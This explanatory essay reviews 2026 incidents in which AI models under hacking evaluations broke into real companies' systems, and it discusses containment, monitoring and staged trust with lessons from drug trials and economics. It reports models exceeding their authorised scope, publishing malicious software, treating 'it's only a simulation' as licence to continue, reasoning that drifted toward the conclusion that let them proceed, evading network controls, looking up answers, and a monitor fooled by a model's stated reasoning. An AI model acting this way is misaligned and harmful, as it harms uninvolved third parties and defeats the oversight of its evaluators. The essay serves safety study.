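Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had broken into another company. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have obtained internet access. In six of those runs, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations.

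Irregular had built the test environments. Anthropic told the models in its instructions that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

In four of the six runs, the target was a company that Irregular thought it had made up. Its engineers had checked the name but missed a little-known website that used it. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data.

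In the fifth run, Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library that programmers use. It stayed there for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the sixth run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

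Anthropic stopped all its hacking evaluations on July 23, the day it began the review, and notified the organisations four days later. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

The evaluators thought the exercise was harmless, but it reached real targets. For them, it was the loaded gun case in the table of actual and believed stakes. The models' beliefs are much harder to establish.

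### How the three models reacted

All three models came across signs that their targets were real. The table's middle column describes what they did during the incidents. The right-hand column comes from Anthropic's fuller assessment in September, in which researchers restarted the models from chosen points in the record, sometimes after editing the evidence the models saw.

| Model | During the incident | When researchers reran it |
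|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Recognised that the company was real and carried on in all four runs | Attacked significantly less often when clues showed that nobody had authorised the attack |
| Mythos 5 | Wrote that publishing the software would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation | Stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous |
| Internal research model | Stopped when it concluded that the target was real | Carried on in most reruns |

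In July, Anthropic found these reactions somewhat reassuring because only the newest model stopped. It also warned that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. Each model had a different exercise and saw different evidence, and two of the three had only a single run. The reruns give further reason for doubt, since they suggest that the newest model may have stopped by luck.

Anthropic also withdrew part of its first explanation. In July, it had written that the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the simulation. It based this mostly on what the models wrote while they worked. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence the model had seen, without the history of the run, those copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards the conclusion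 that allowed it to continue.

The UK institute's follow-up study supports this. In simulated repeats of the July test, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that the attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

Evaluation awareness is a safety hazard as well as a measurement problem. Mythos 5 treated the idea that it was in a test as a reason to go ahead, and its actions affected real people. An evaluator who says "this is only a simulation" to make a test run smoothly gives the model the same reason, which puts people at risk if the statement is false.

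Newer models seem less willing to cause this kind of harm, but they are still far from safe. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted area. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of cases, compared with roughly 30 percent for its successor Mythos 5.1 and for Claude Opus 5. The risk of a test depends on willingness as well as ability, so anyone reassessing it needs to measure both. In a related simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, the two newer models did harm only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so nobody can be sure what they would have done on the real internet.

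### Two reviews with different rates

The institute found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8 percent. Anthropic's first review found break-ins in six of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The first rate is nearly 2,000 times the second, but the institute's tests weren't necessarily 2,000 times as dangerous.

The institute looked at a single difficult challenge in which every agent had internet access and was free to use it. Anthropic looked at every run, across many exercises, in which a model could have obtained internet access, and most of those models may never have tried to get it. The mix of models also differed. At the institute, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 21 percent of its runs, Sol in 3 percent, and the other five models in none of their 44 runs.

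The two organisations also counted different things. The institute included failed attempts, such as the code that the maintainer refused, while Anthropic reported cases in which a model gained unauthorised access to someone's systems. Anthropic's first search missed some transcripts. In August, it found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. This brought Anthropic's total to four incidents in seven runs. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no further case of similar severity.

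Even the institute's 122 runs don't give a reliable rate of how often agents go out of bounds, because the agents could affect each other. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. The one run in which Sol went out of bounds involved a login token that another company's agent had left in public. If the first agent had stayed within bounds, some of the others might have too.

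Irregular says that such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, but it runs at least thousands of them before a model's release. If the rate were one in 10,000, a batch of 10,000 independent simulations would have a 63 percent chance of at least one incident.

The same faulty environment affected other companies. Irregular told OpenAI on July 29 that an OpenAI model had broken into a real website. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reports that Meta was also affected and that Irregular declined to say whether any other clients were.

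### OpenAI's decision to continue

OpenAI had an early chance to stop the evaluation that ended in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and staff traced the suspicious activity to agents in a hacking evaluation. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. On July 5, after an outage, responders discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed the evaluations on July 7. A team inside OpenAI had seen agents get forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the repairs didn't understand how serious this was. By July 8, agents had found another way onto the internet, and between July 11 and 13 they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI didn't detect suspicious activity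 again until July 19, three days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, and connected the two events on July 20. In the meantime, Hugging Face had to investigate an attack by an unknown model. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

### Whether hacking tests need the open internet

The incidents started a dispute about internet access in AI evaluations. Irregular acknowledges that access may let a model escape its test environment but says controlled access is sometimes critical. A sealed test can understate a model's ability, and a company that relies on it may release the model with weak safeguards. Criminals could then use the model against far more people than any test would affect. Outsiders are therefore at risk whether or not the test is sealed.

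In July's test, the institute also saw an agent try to manipulate real people in this way for the first time. A sealed test with a simulated software maintainer would have been less conclusive, because anyone could have argued that the model knew the maintainer wasn't real.

One argument against open access is that the maintainer never agreed to take part, yet had to fend off a persistent attacker so that a government body could measure an AI model. If no loss is acceptable for someone who hasn't consented, the test was unacceptable however much evaluators learned from it. The companies that Claude broke into were worse off because they didn't know about the attack, so they couldn't limit the damage or seek compensation. Martin writes that significant questions about legal liability remain open. Until they are settled, evaluators can leave strangers' losses out when they weigh the risks of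 a test.

The argument from realism also justifies less internet access than it first appears to. A sealed test can understate a model's ability only if the model fails, because a model that gets into the simulated network without the internet has shown that it can. The agents in the institute's test needed the internet to download tools, which doesn't require access to every person and company online. The institute already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so it evidently could do most of its work without open access.

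Open internet access can also spoil the measurement. OpenAI's evaluation was meant to test whether a model could find and exploit a weakness in a piece of software, but the agents went online to look for the answers. A high score obtained that way would have reflected skill at cheating, which is worth knowing about, rather than the skill being tested.

The case for running tests on the open internet is weak for tests of technical ability. It's stronger for tests of how a model treats strangers, since a model may excuse its behaviour by saying they are simulated. Even then, an evaluator can recruit real people who agree to take part, though the test will surprise them less.

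### What evaluators changed

UK AISI paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations after the incident. On October 1, the institute announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had tightened its internet access controls, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs evaluations. It was then able to resume most of the paused evaluations.

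Internet access used to be standard in the institute's hacking tests, but evaluators now have to justify it each time. This is the most important of the changes, because it makes someone ask whether a test needs internet access, which nobody had asked soon enough. But a decision to deny access protects outsiders only if someone tests the barrier, ideally by attacking it. Anthropic and OpenAI had both intended to keep their models off the internet, but nobody had checked that Anthropic's connection was closed, and OpenAI's agents found a way around the controls.

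Live monitoring would have caught the institute's agents sooner, but it's hard to do well. Irregular points out that almost all the activity in a hacking test is suspicious, so ordinary security tools flag what the model is supposed to be doing. The monitor has to detect the one attack aimed at the wrong target, often hundreds of steps into a run.

Anthropic checked whether its new monitors would have caught its own incidents. The monitors that watch a run live and block dangerous actions caught them reliably. Another set, which reviews the model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because it classified everything as simulated based on that reasoning. Monitors should therefore give more weight to where a model's actions go, such as an address on the real internet, than to how the model describes them.

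Stating the scope clearly is the easiest remedy. The instructions in Anthropic's four incidents never specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. Irregular says that in its scenario the model did receive the simulated target's internal address, but a model can know where its target is without knowing that everything else is forbidden. Anthropic thinks clear limits would probably have kept Claude off the internet, and the reruns of Opus 4.7 give this some support.

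Mythos 5 carried on despite fairly strong hints that it was doing harm, which is a reason not to depend on instructions. In *Securing AI testing environments* (November 2026), the Australian Signals Directorate likewise warned against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It also advised organisations to test their emergency shutdown procedures before they need them.

The institute's last change is to check that each task is correctly specified and that the model can solve it in the intended way. In some of the July runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going out of bounds. Such mistakes can't be the whole explanation, because agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had everything they needed. OpenAI has similar evidence. Before the Hugging Face incident, its models had never correctly answered 198 of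 the 898 tasks in the evaluation (22 percent). Those tasks made up 93 percent of the ones that agents discussed with each other during the incident, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

Evaluators need hard tasks to find the limit of a model's ability, so they can't remove every task that models fail. But they can make sure that each task has a solution and give the model an acceptable way to stop. A model that can report "I could not do this" and end the run has less reason to look for a solution outside the test. In the January incident, Claude could not abort its task, which suggests that some tests gave the model no way to stop.

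Some advocate containment as the main defence, and others advocate good behaviour by the model. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls alone can prevent a repeat as agents become more capable. These views are compatible, since evaluators can design containment on the assumption that the model will attack it while developers train the model to behave well without relying on containment, and both should do so.

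### New standards and outside reviews

In October 2026, the three US agencies responsible for technical standards, signals intelligence and cybersecurity (NIST, NSA and CISA) issued ten voluntary practices for training and testing AI agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) advises organisations to give agents a clear scope, let them connect only to approved addresses where possible, and expect them to often find and exploit mistakes in the set-up. It also recommends a channel through which outsiders can report that an agent has harmed them. Such a channel depends on outsiders noticing the intrusion, which the two organisations that Anthropic reached had not done.

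The agencies define a "near-miss" as an event that wasn't itself an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. OpenAI's alert of June 27 would have been at least a near-miss. After such an event, the agencies advise verifying and strengthening containment before letting agents resume. OpenAI made repairs before it resumed, but the agents soon found a different weakness. Searching for weaknesses that agents might use next is a much stronger check than repairing the one they have already used.

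UK AISI is also working on standards. In October, it set out the technical practices it thinks AI developers need most urgently, and it plans to develop them with industry. Irregular has promised a white paper on how to run hacking evaluations safely.

Outside reviewers have examined some of the incidents, but within limits the companies set. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI asked them to look only at events between July 7 and 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period includes the break-in but not the June alert or the decision to let the run continue.

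Anthropic has given METR more freedom, under an agreement that covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks at first, and the two can extend it. The UK institute also said in August that it intended to have METR review its case. METR wants such investigations to become routine, with companies logging every incident and independent researchers examining or at least checking the most serious ones, The Decoder reports in *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

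At the end of August, METR (2026) wrote that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties during its own evaluations.

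## Raising the stakes step by step

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute gave its test agents open internet access from the first run. It could instead have started each model on a sealed network, then allowed a few approved websites, and opened more of the internet only if the model stayed within bounds. Netflix similarly starts a software test with 1 percent of its users and then widens it. An early failure then does little harm, and each success is a reason to risk a bit more.

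Raising the stakes step by step works only if testers discover any failure before the next step begins, and if good results at one level are evidence of how the tested party will behave at the next. It doesn't work if the tested party knows that the stakes will rise and behaves well at the low levels just to reach the high ones.

### One volunteer before the rest

Doctors testing a new drug raise the dose in steps because nobody knows beforehand how much people can tolerate. In early cancer trials, they often follow the 3+3 rule. They give a low dose to three patients and wait, usually for several weeks. If none of the three has a severe side effect, the next three patients get a higher dose. If one does, three more patients get the same dose, and the doctors raise it only if none of them has a severe side effect. Once two patients at the same dose have had severe side effects, the doctors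 stop raising it and usually settle on the dose below.

With groups this small, doctors can miss a dangerous dose. Suppose a dose causes severe side effects in 30 percent of patients. The chance that the first three are all well is 0.7³, or 34 percent. The chance that exactly one falls ill and the next three are well is another 15 percent, so the doctors would go on to a higher dose about half the time. Even a dose that harms half of patients would pass 17 percent of the time. Someone with advanced cancer may accept those odds for the chance of a treatment, which a healthy volunteer doesn't need.

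On March 13, 2006, researchers in London gave healthy volunteers an antibody called TGN1412, which stimulates the immune system and had never been tried on people. The trial was supposed to proceed in steps, with 32 volunteers in groups of eight, six getting the drug and two a placebo. But the researchers left hardly any time between one volunteer and the next.

According to the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007), the first volunteer received the drug at 8:00, and the others followed at ten-minute intervals. Symptoms began one to two hours after a dose, so the first volunteer could not have felt ill before 9:00, when the sixth and last dose of the drug was due. All six needed intensive care by midnight, and all survived. A pause of a few hours after the first dose would probably have spared five of them. The trial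 would have lost almost no information, since the first volunteer's reaction was enough to show that the dose was dangerous.

The researchers knew the drug might set off a violent immune reaction but rated the risk as low. The information sheet for volunteers gave "practical reasons" for staggering the doses, and the regulator's medical assessor did not question the intervals.

The dose was 500 times smaller than the one that had proved safe in animals (Attarwala, 2010, *TGN1412*). But four months before the trial, Britain's Academy of Medical Sciences had warned that some drugs, including most antibodies of this type, are so specific to their human target that they have little effect on the animals used for safety tests. If so, the animal tests were hardly a lower-stakes step, and dividing the safe animal dose by 500 gave a false sense of safety.

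Regulators have since asked researchers to dose one volunteer before the rest. CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials* reports that a British expert group had recommended this for novel and potentially riskier drugs, with enough time for any bad reaction to develop before the next person's dose. In 2007, the European Medicines Agency issued a guideline on the risks of first trials in humans. It revised the guideline after a volunteer died in a French trial in 2016, according to *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development*.

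Dosing one person first works best for catching harm that is fast and common. The drug TGN1412 made everyone who received it ill within hours, so one volunteer would have been enough to reveal the danger. If a drug harms one person in ten, the first volunteer will be fine nine times out of ten. Waiting a day before dosing the others also won't reveal harm that takes a week to appear.

The Royal Statistical Society wants each trial plan to justify the interval between volunteers and the size of the dose steps, and to state how long laboratory results take. A blood test can't help prevent the next dose if the result arrives after that dose has been given. AI evaluators had a similar problem in 2026, when months of test runs seemed free of problems only because nobody had checked them.

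### What a clean record shows

Two days after the TGN1412 trial, people interviewed on BBC radio stressed that first trials rarely cause serious harm. That record came mainly from chemical drugs. When the regulator looked for first trials of antibodies like TGN1412, it reviewed 40 it had approved since May 2004.

There is a simple way to work out how much reassurance a clean record can give. As with the Petrov Day button, the chance that *n* independent trials all go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is now the failure rate. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives roughly

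*p* = 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. After 300 clean trials it is 1 percent, since a system that failed 1 percent of the time would get through 300 trials without a failure only about one time in 20. The true rate may be zero, but the record can't show that. Even if all 40 antibody trials had gone ahead without serious harm, the bound would have been about 7 percent.

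Testing for very rare failures takes an impractical number of trials. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites a calculation for self-driving cars. To show with 95 percent confidence that its cars kill no more people per mile than average American drivers, a company would need 275 million miles without a death, which is farther than any company can drive before deployment.

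A company can start with a claim that needs less evidence. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) uses new aircraft as an example. The Airbus A320 series had made more than 62 million flights, but there might be only a thousand test flights before certification. Those test flights can't show that the type will be safe for its whole life. But at first the regulator needs confidence only in the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If those months go well, they add to the evidence for the next six, when the fleet is larger.

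Bishop and colleagues calculate how much further operation each accident-free period can justify. An assessor starts with some confidence, based on evidence such as design reviews and simulations, that the system has no fault that could cause an accident. They then make the most pessimistic assumption about how often the system would fail if it did have such a fault. The table shows how confident the assessor must be at the start to end up 95 percent confident that the next period will also be free of accidents.

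| Next period of use, compared with the accident-free record so far | Initial confidence needed |
|---|---|
| Half as much | 72% |
| The same amount | 82% |
| 5 times as much | 92% |
| 100 times as much | 95% |

A clean record can partly justify a small increase in stakes. For a hundredfold increase, though, the assessor has to be about 95 percent sure before seeing any record, so the clean period adds almost nothing to the case for it.

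The periods in the table measure total use, so a growing fleet uses them up quickly. In one example, five self-driving vehicles work on a restricted site for two years without an accident, and the assessor's initial confidence is 92 percent. That record would cover the same five vehicles for another ten years. If the owner instead adds ten vehicles a month, the record would cover only the next ten months. Adding three a month for the first year, and ten a month after that, keeps the covered period above 15 months.

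All these calculations assume that the chance of failure stays the same, so the 3/*n* bound holds only at the stakes tested. Suppose a clerk turns down 300 bribes of £50. If the offers were independent, we can conclude that the clerk would accept at most about 1 percent of such offers. The formula has no term for the size of the bribe, so it gives no bound for bribes of £50,000. In experiments that varied the sum, some people became less honest as it grew, and others became more honest. The 300 refusals also may not be independent, since they could all come from one decision never to take small bribes.

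Evidence from one setting can carry over to another, but it usually counts for much less there. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that has handled 1,000 traffic situations in winter without a failure and will now drive in summer. Although the assessor is 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous, the 1,000 winter situations count for only about 120 summer ones. Raising the stakes usually means going the other way, from easier conditions to harder ones, so there is less reason to expect the record to hold. Retraining the car's software also puts the old record in doubt.

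Businesses face the same limit when they try out a supplier. *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson, 1999) studies buyers who place a trial order with a firm in a developing country to learn whether it could carry out a large project. A supplier that botches an order for 500 shirts would probably botch one for 50,000, but a supplier that delivers the 500 on time may still lack the machines for the larger order.

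### A cheat who waits

Unlike a drug, which has no plans, a person can act harmless when the stakes are low in order to be trusted with higher ones. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) analyses dealings in which one party has to decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain. Because promises prove nothing, people become credible by being repeatedly accurate and useful. A dishonest person can build a reputation in the same way, and Sobel describes when that person benefits from exploiting it.

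An invented example shows when a cheat will wait. A shop owner wants to know whether she can trust a new assistant to take £10,000 to the bank. She first gives him £100, checks that the money arrives, and increases the sum after every honest trip. The assistant is a thief who knows how she will increase the sums. He can steal only once, because she will then dismiss him, and a pound on the next trip is worth 90p to him now.

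If the bag holds *s* today and *s*′ on the next trip, he compares stealing *s* now with a later theft worth 0.9*s*′ to him. He waits whenever *s*′ is more than 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times *s*.

| Owner's schedule | Value to him of waiting one trip, per £1 in the bag now | Steps to at least £10,000 | What he steals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum rises by 10% each time | 99p | 49 | £100, on the first trip |
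| Sum doubles each time | £1.80 | 7 | £12,800, at the top |
| Sum doubles, but he thinks each trip has a 50% chance of being the last | 90p | 7 | £100, on the first trip |

When the sum doubles after each trip, the thief makes seven honest trips and steals the money on the eighth. An honest assistant would have the same record after seven trips, so the owner has learned nothing about whether the thief is honest and is about to hand him £12,800. Rises of 10 percent expose the thief at once, but an honest assistant then needs 49 of them to reach the full amount.

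This thief is also unusually impatient. If he valued the next trip at 99 percent of this one, he would wait whenever the sum was due to rise by more than about 1 percent. Going from £100 to £10,000 in 1 percent increases would take 463 steps. The owner doesn't know how patient he is, so she can't be sure that any schedule is slow enough.

The bottom row shows a way to raise the sum faster. If the thief thinks there is a 50 percent chance that this trip is his last, he values the next one at only 0.45 of this one, so the sum would have to rise more than 2.2-fold to make him wait. But he has to believe the arrangement might end. If the owner actually ended it after half of all trips, only one honest assistant in 128 would get through the seven steps. She could instead just say that she does, but that would work only until assistants talked to each other.

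The example assumes that the thief gains nothing from honest trips. If the owner pays him £10 for each one, he has a reason to hide that he is a thief. When the amount in the bag rises by 10 percent at a time, waiting costs him only 1 percent of that amount, so he now stays honest until the bag holds more than £1,000.

It also assumes that if he steals, he loses only future dealings with the owner. If he expects a £500 fine, he won't take any smaller sum, so the early trips won't show whether he can be trusted, however slowly the amounts rise. A penalty protects the owner's money, but it raises the smallest sum that can test him.

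She could give him a sealed bag that he thinks contains £10,000 but is mostly paper, instead of raising the sum slowly. He may suspect a trap, though, if the sum suddenly jumps from £100.

### Who sets the schedule

*Starting Small and Commitment* (2002), by the economist Joel Watson, offers a more hopeful answer to the problem of the patient cheat. It models a long partnership in which neither side knows whether the other is trustworthy. The partners decide together how much to put at stake, and either can betray the other at any time. In the most efficient equilibria, where neither partner could do better by changing plans alone, the stakes generally start small and grow, and the partners quickly reveal whether they are trustworthy. Two trustworthy partners can cooperate this way no matter how little they trust each other at first.

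The owner's slow schedule shows why this can work. If the first sum is small enough, she can afford to try almost anyone, and if the next is only slightly larger, a thief has no reason to wait for it. A research grant summary on the website Grantome applies the idea to treaties on arms reductions and troop withdrawals, where countries rarely make huge agreements quickly. When the first steps are small, a country that wouldn't benefit from long-term cooperation may cheat early, while little is at stake.

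This answer has a weakness, which is that it assumes the partners will keep to the schedule, the "commitment" in Watson's title. Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, looks for schedules that survive even if the partners can renegotiate along the way, and under those the types separate more slowly. After ten honest trips, the shop owner may feel silly raising the amount by only 10 percent and jump straight to £10,000. An assistant who plans to steal and expects this jump has a good reason to stay honest until then. A schedule meant to expose cheats should therefore be fixed in advance, like an abort rule, and the tested party has to believe that success won't speed it up.

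Starting small can also be useful when it doesn't reveal who is untrustworthy. In *Gradualism in a principal-agent interaction*, Baghirov (2021) considers an official who hires a firm for a project lasting up to three years without knowing whether the firm shares the official's aims. If most of the work comes later, even a firm with different aims does the early work well to keep the contract. Baghirov tested this online by comparing equal stakes with three schedules that started small. The smaller the start, the stronger the agents' incentive to protect their reputation, and the people hiring them earned more than with equal stakes.

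That result suits the official, who wants the work done, but it is bad for anyone running a safety exercise to find out whom to trust, because the bad firm's early record looks like a good firm's. An organisation that gives new staff small responsibilities first may get good behaviour from them without learning how they would use larger powers.

Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, in *Building rational cooperation on their own* (2019), studied a shorter relationship of two rounds. In each round, each of two anonymous players could either keep some tokens or give the other player three times as many. The tokens a player could keep added up to ten over the two rounds. For example, if each player could keep four or give twelve in the first round, each could keep six or give eighteen in the second. Both players earned more if both gave than if both kept their tokens, but each earned more by keeping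 them, whatever the other did.

Each of the eight sessions had 22 people, who played 20 or 40 two-round games and changed partners after each game. In five sessions, taken from an earlier experiment, a computer divided the stakes between the rounds at random. In the three new sessions, both players proposed a division and the computer picked one of the proposals.

Pairs earned the most when a little under two-thirds of the stakes were in the second round, no matter who chose the split. Players also learned to start small. In the new sessions with 20 games, 36 percent favoured a larger second round at the beginning and 54 percent did by the end.

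Players seemed to benefit from choosing the stakes themselves. Over the last ten games, pairs who had set a roughly even division earned about 19 percent more than pairs who got a similar one from the computer. Andreoni and colleagues suspect that players judged a partner's character by the stakes the partner proposed. But people who propose sensible stakes may also be more cooperative to begin with, and the experiment can't fully separate the two explanations.

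The experiment measured earnings, not how well the first round exposed people who would betray their partner in the second. The theory behind it suggests that raising earnings conflicts with exposing these people. As more of the stakes move to the second round, more people cooperate in the first, including some who plan to cheat later, so cooperation in the first round becomes a weaker predictor of cooperation in the second. People earned the most when the second round was worth nearly twice as much as the first, which is close to the doubling that let the dishonest assistant hide.
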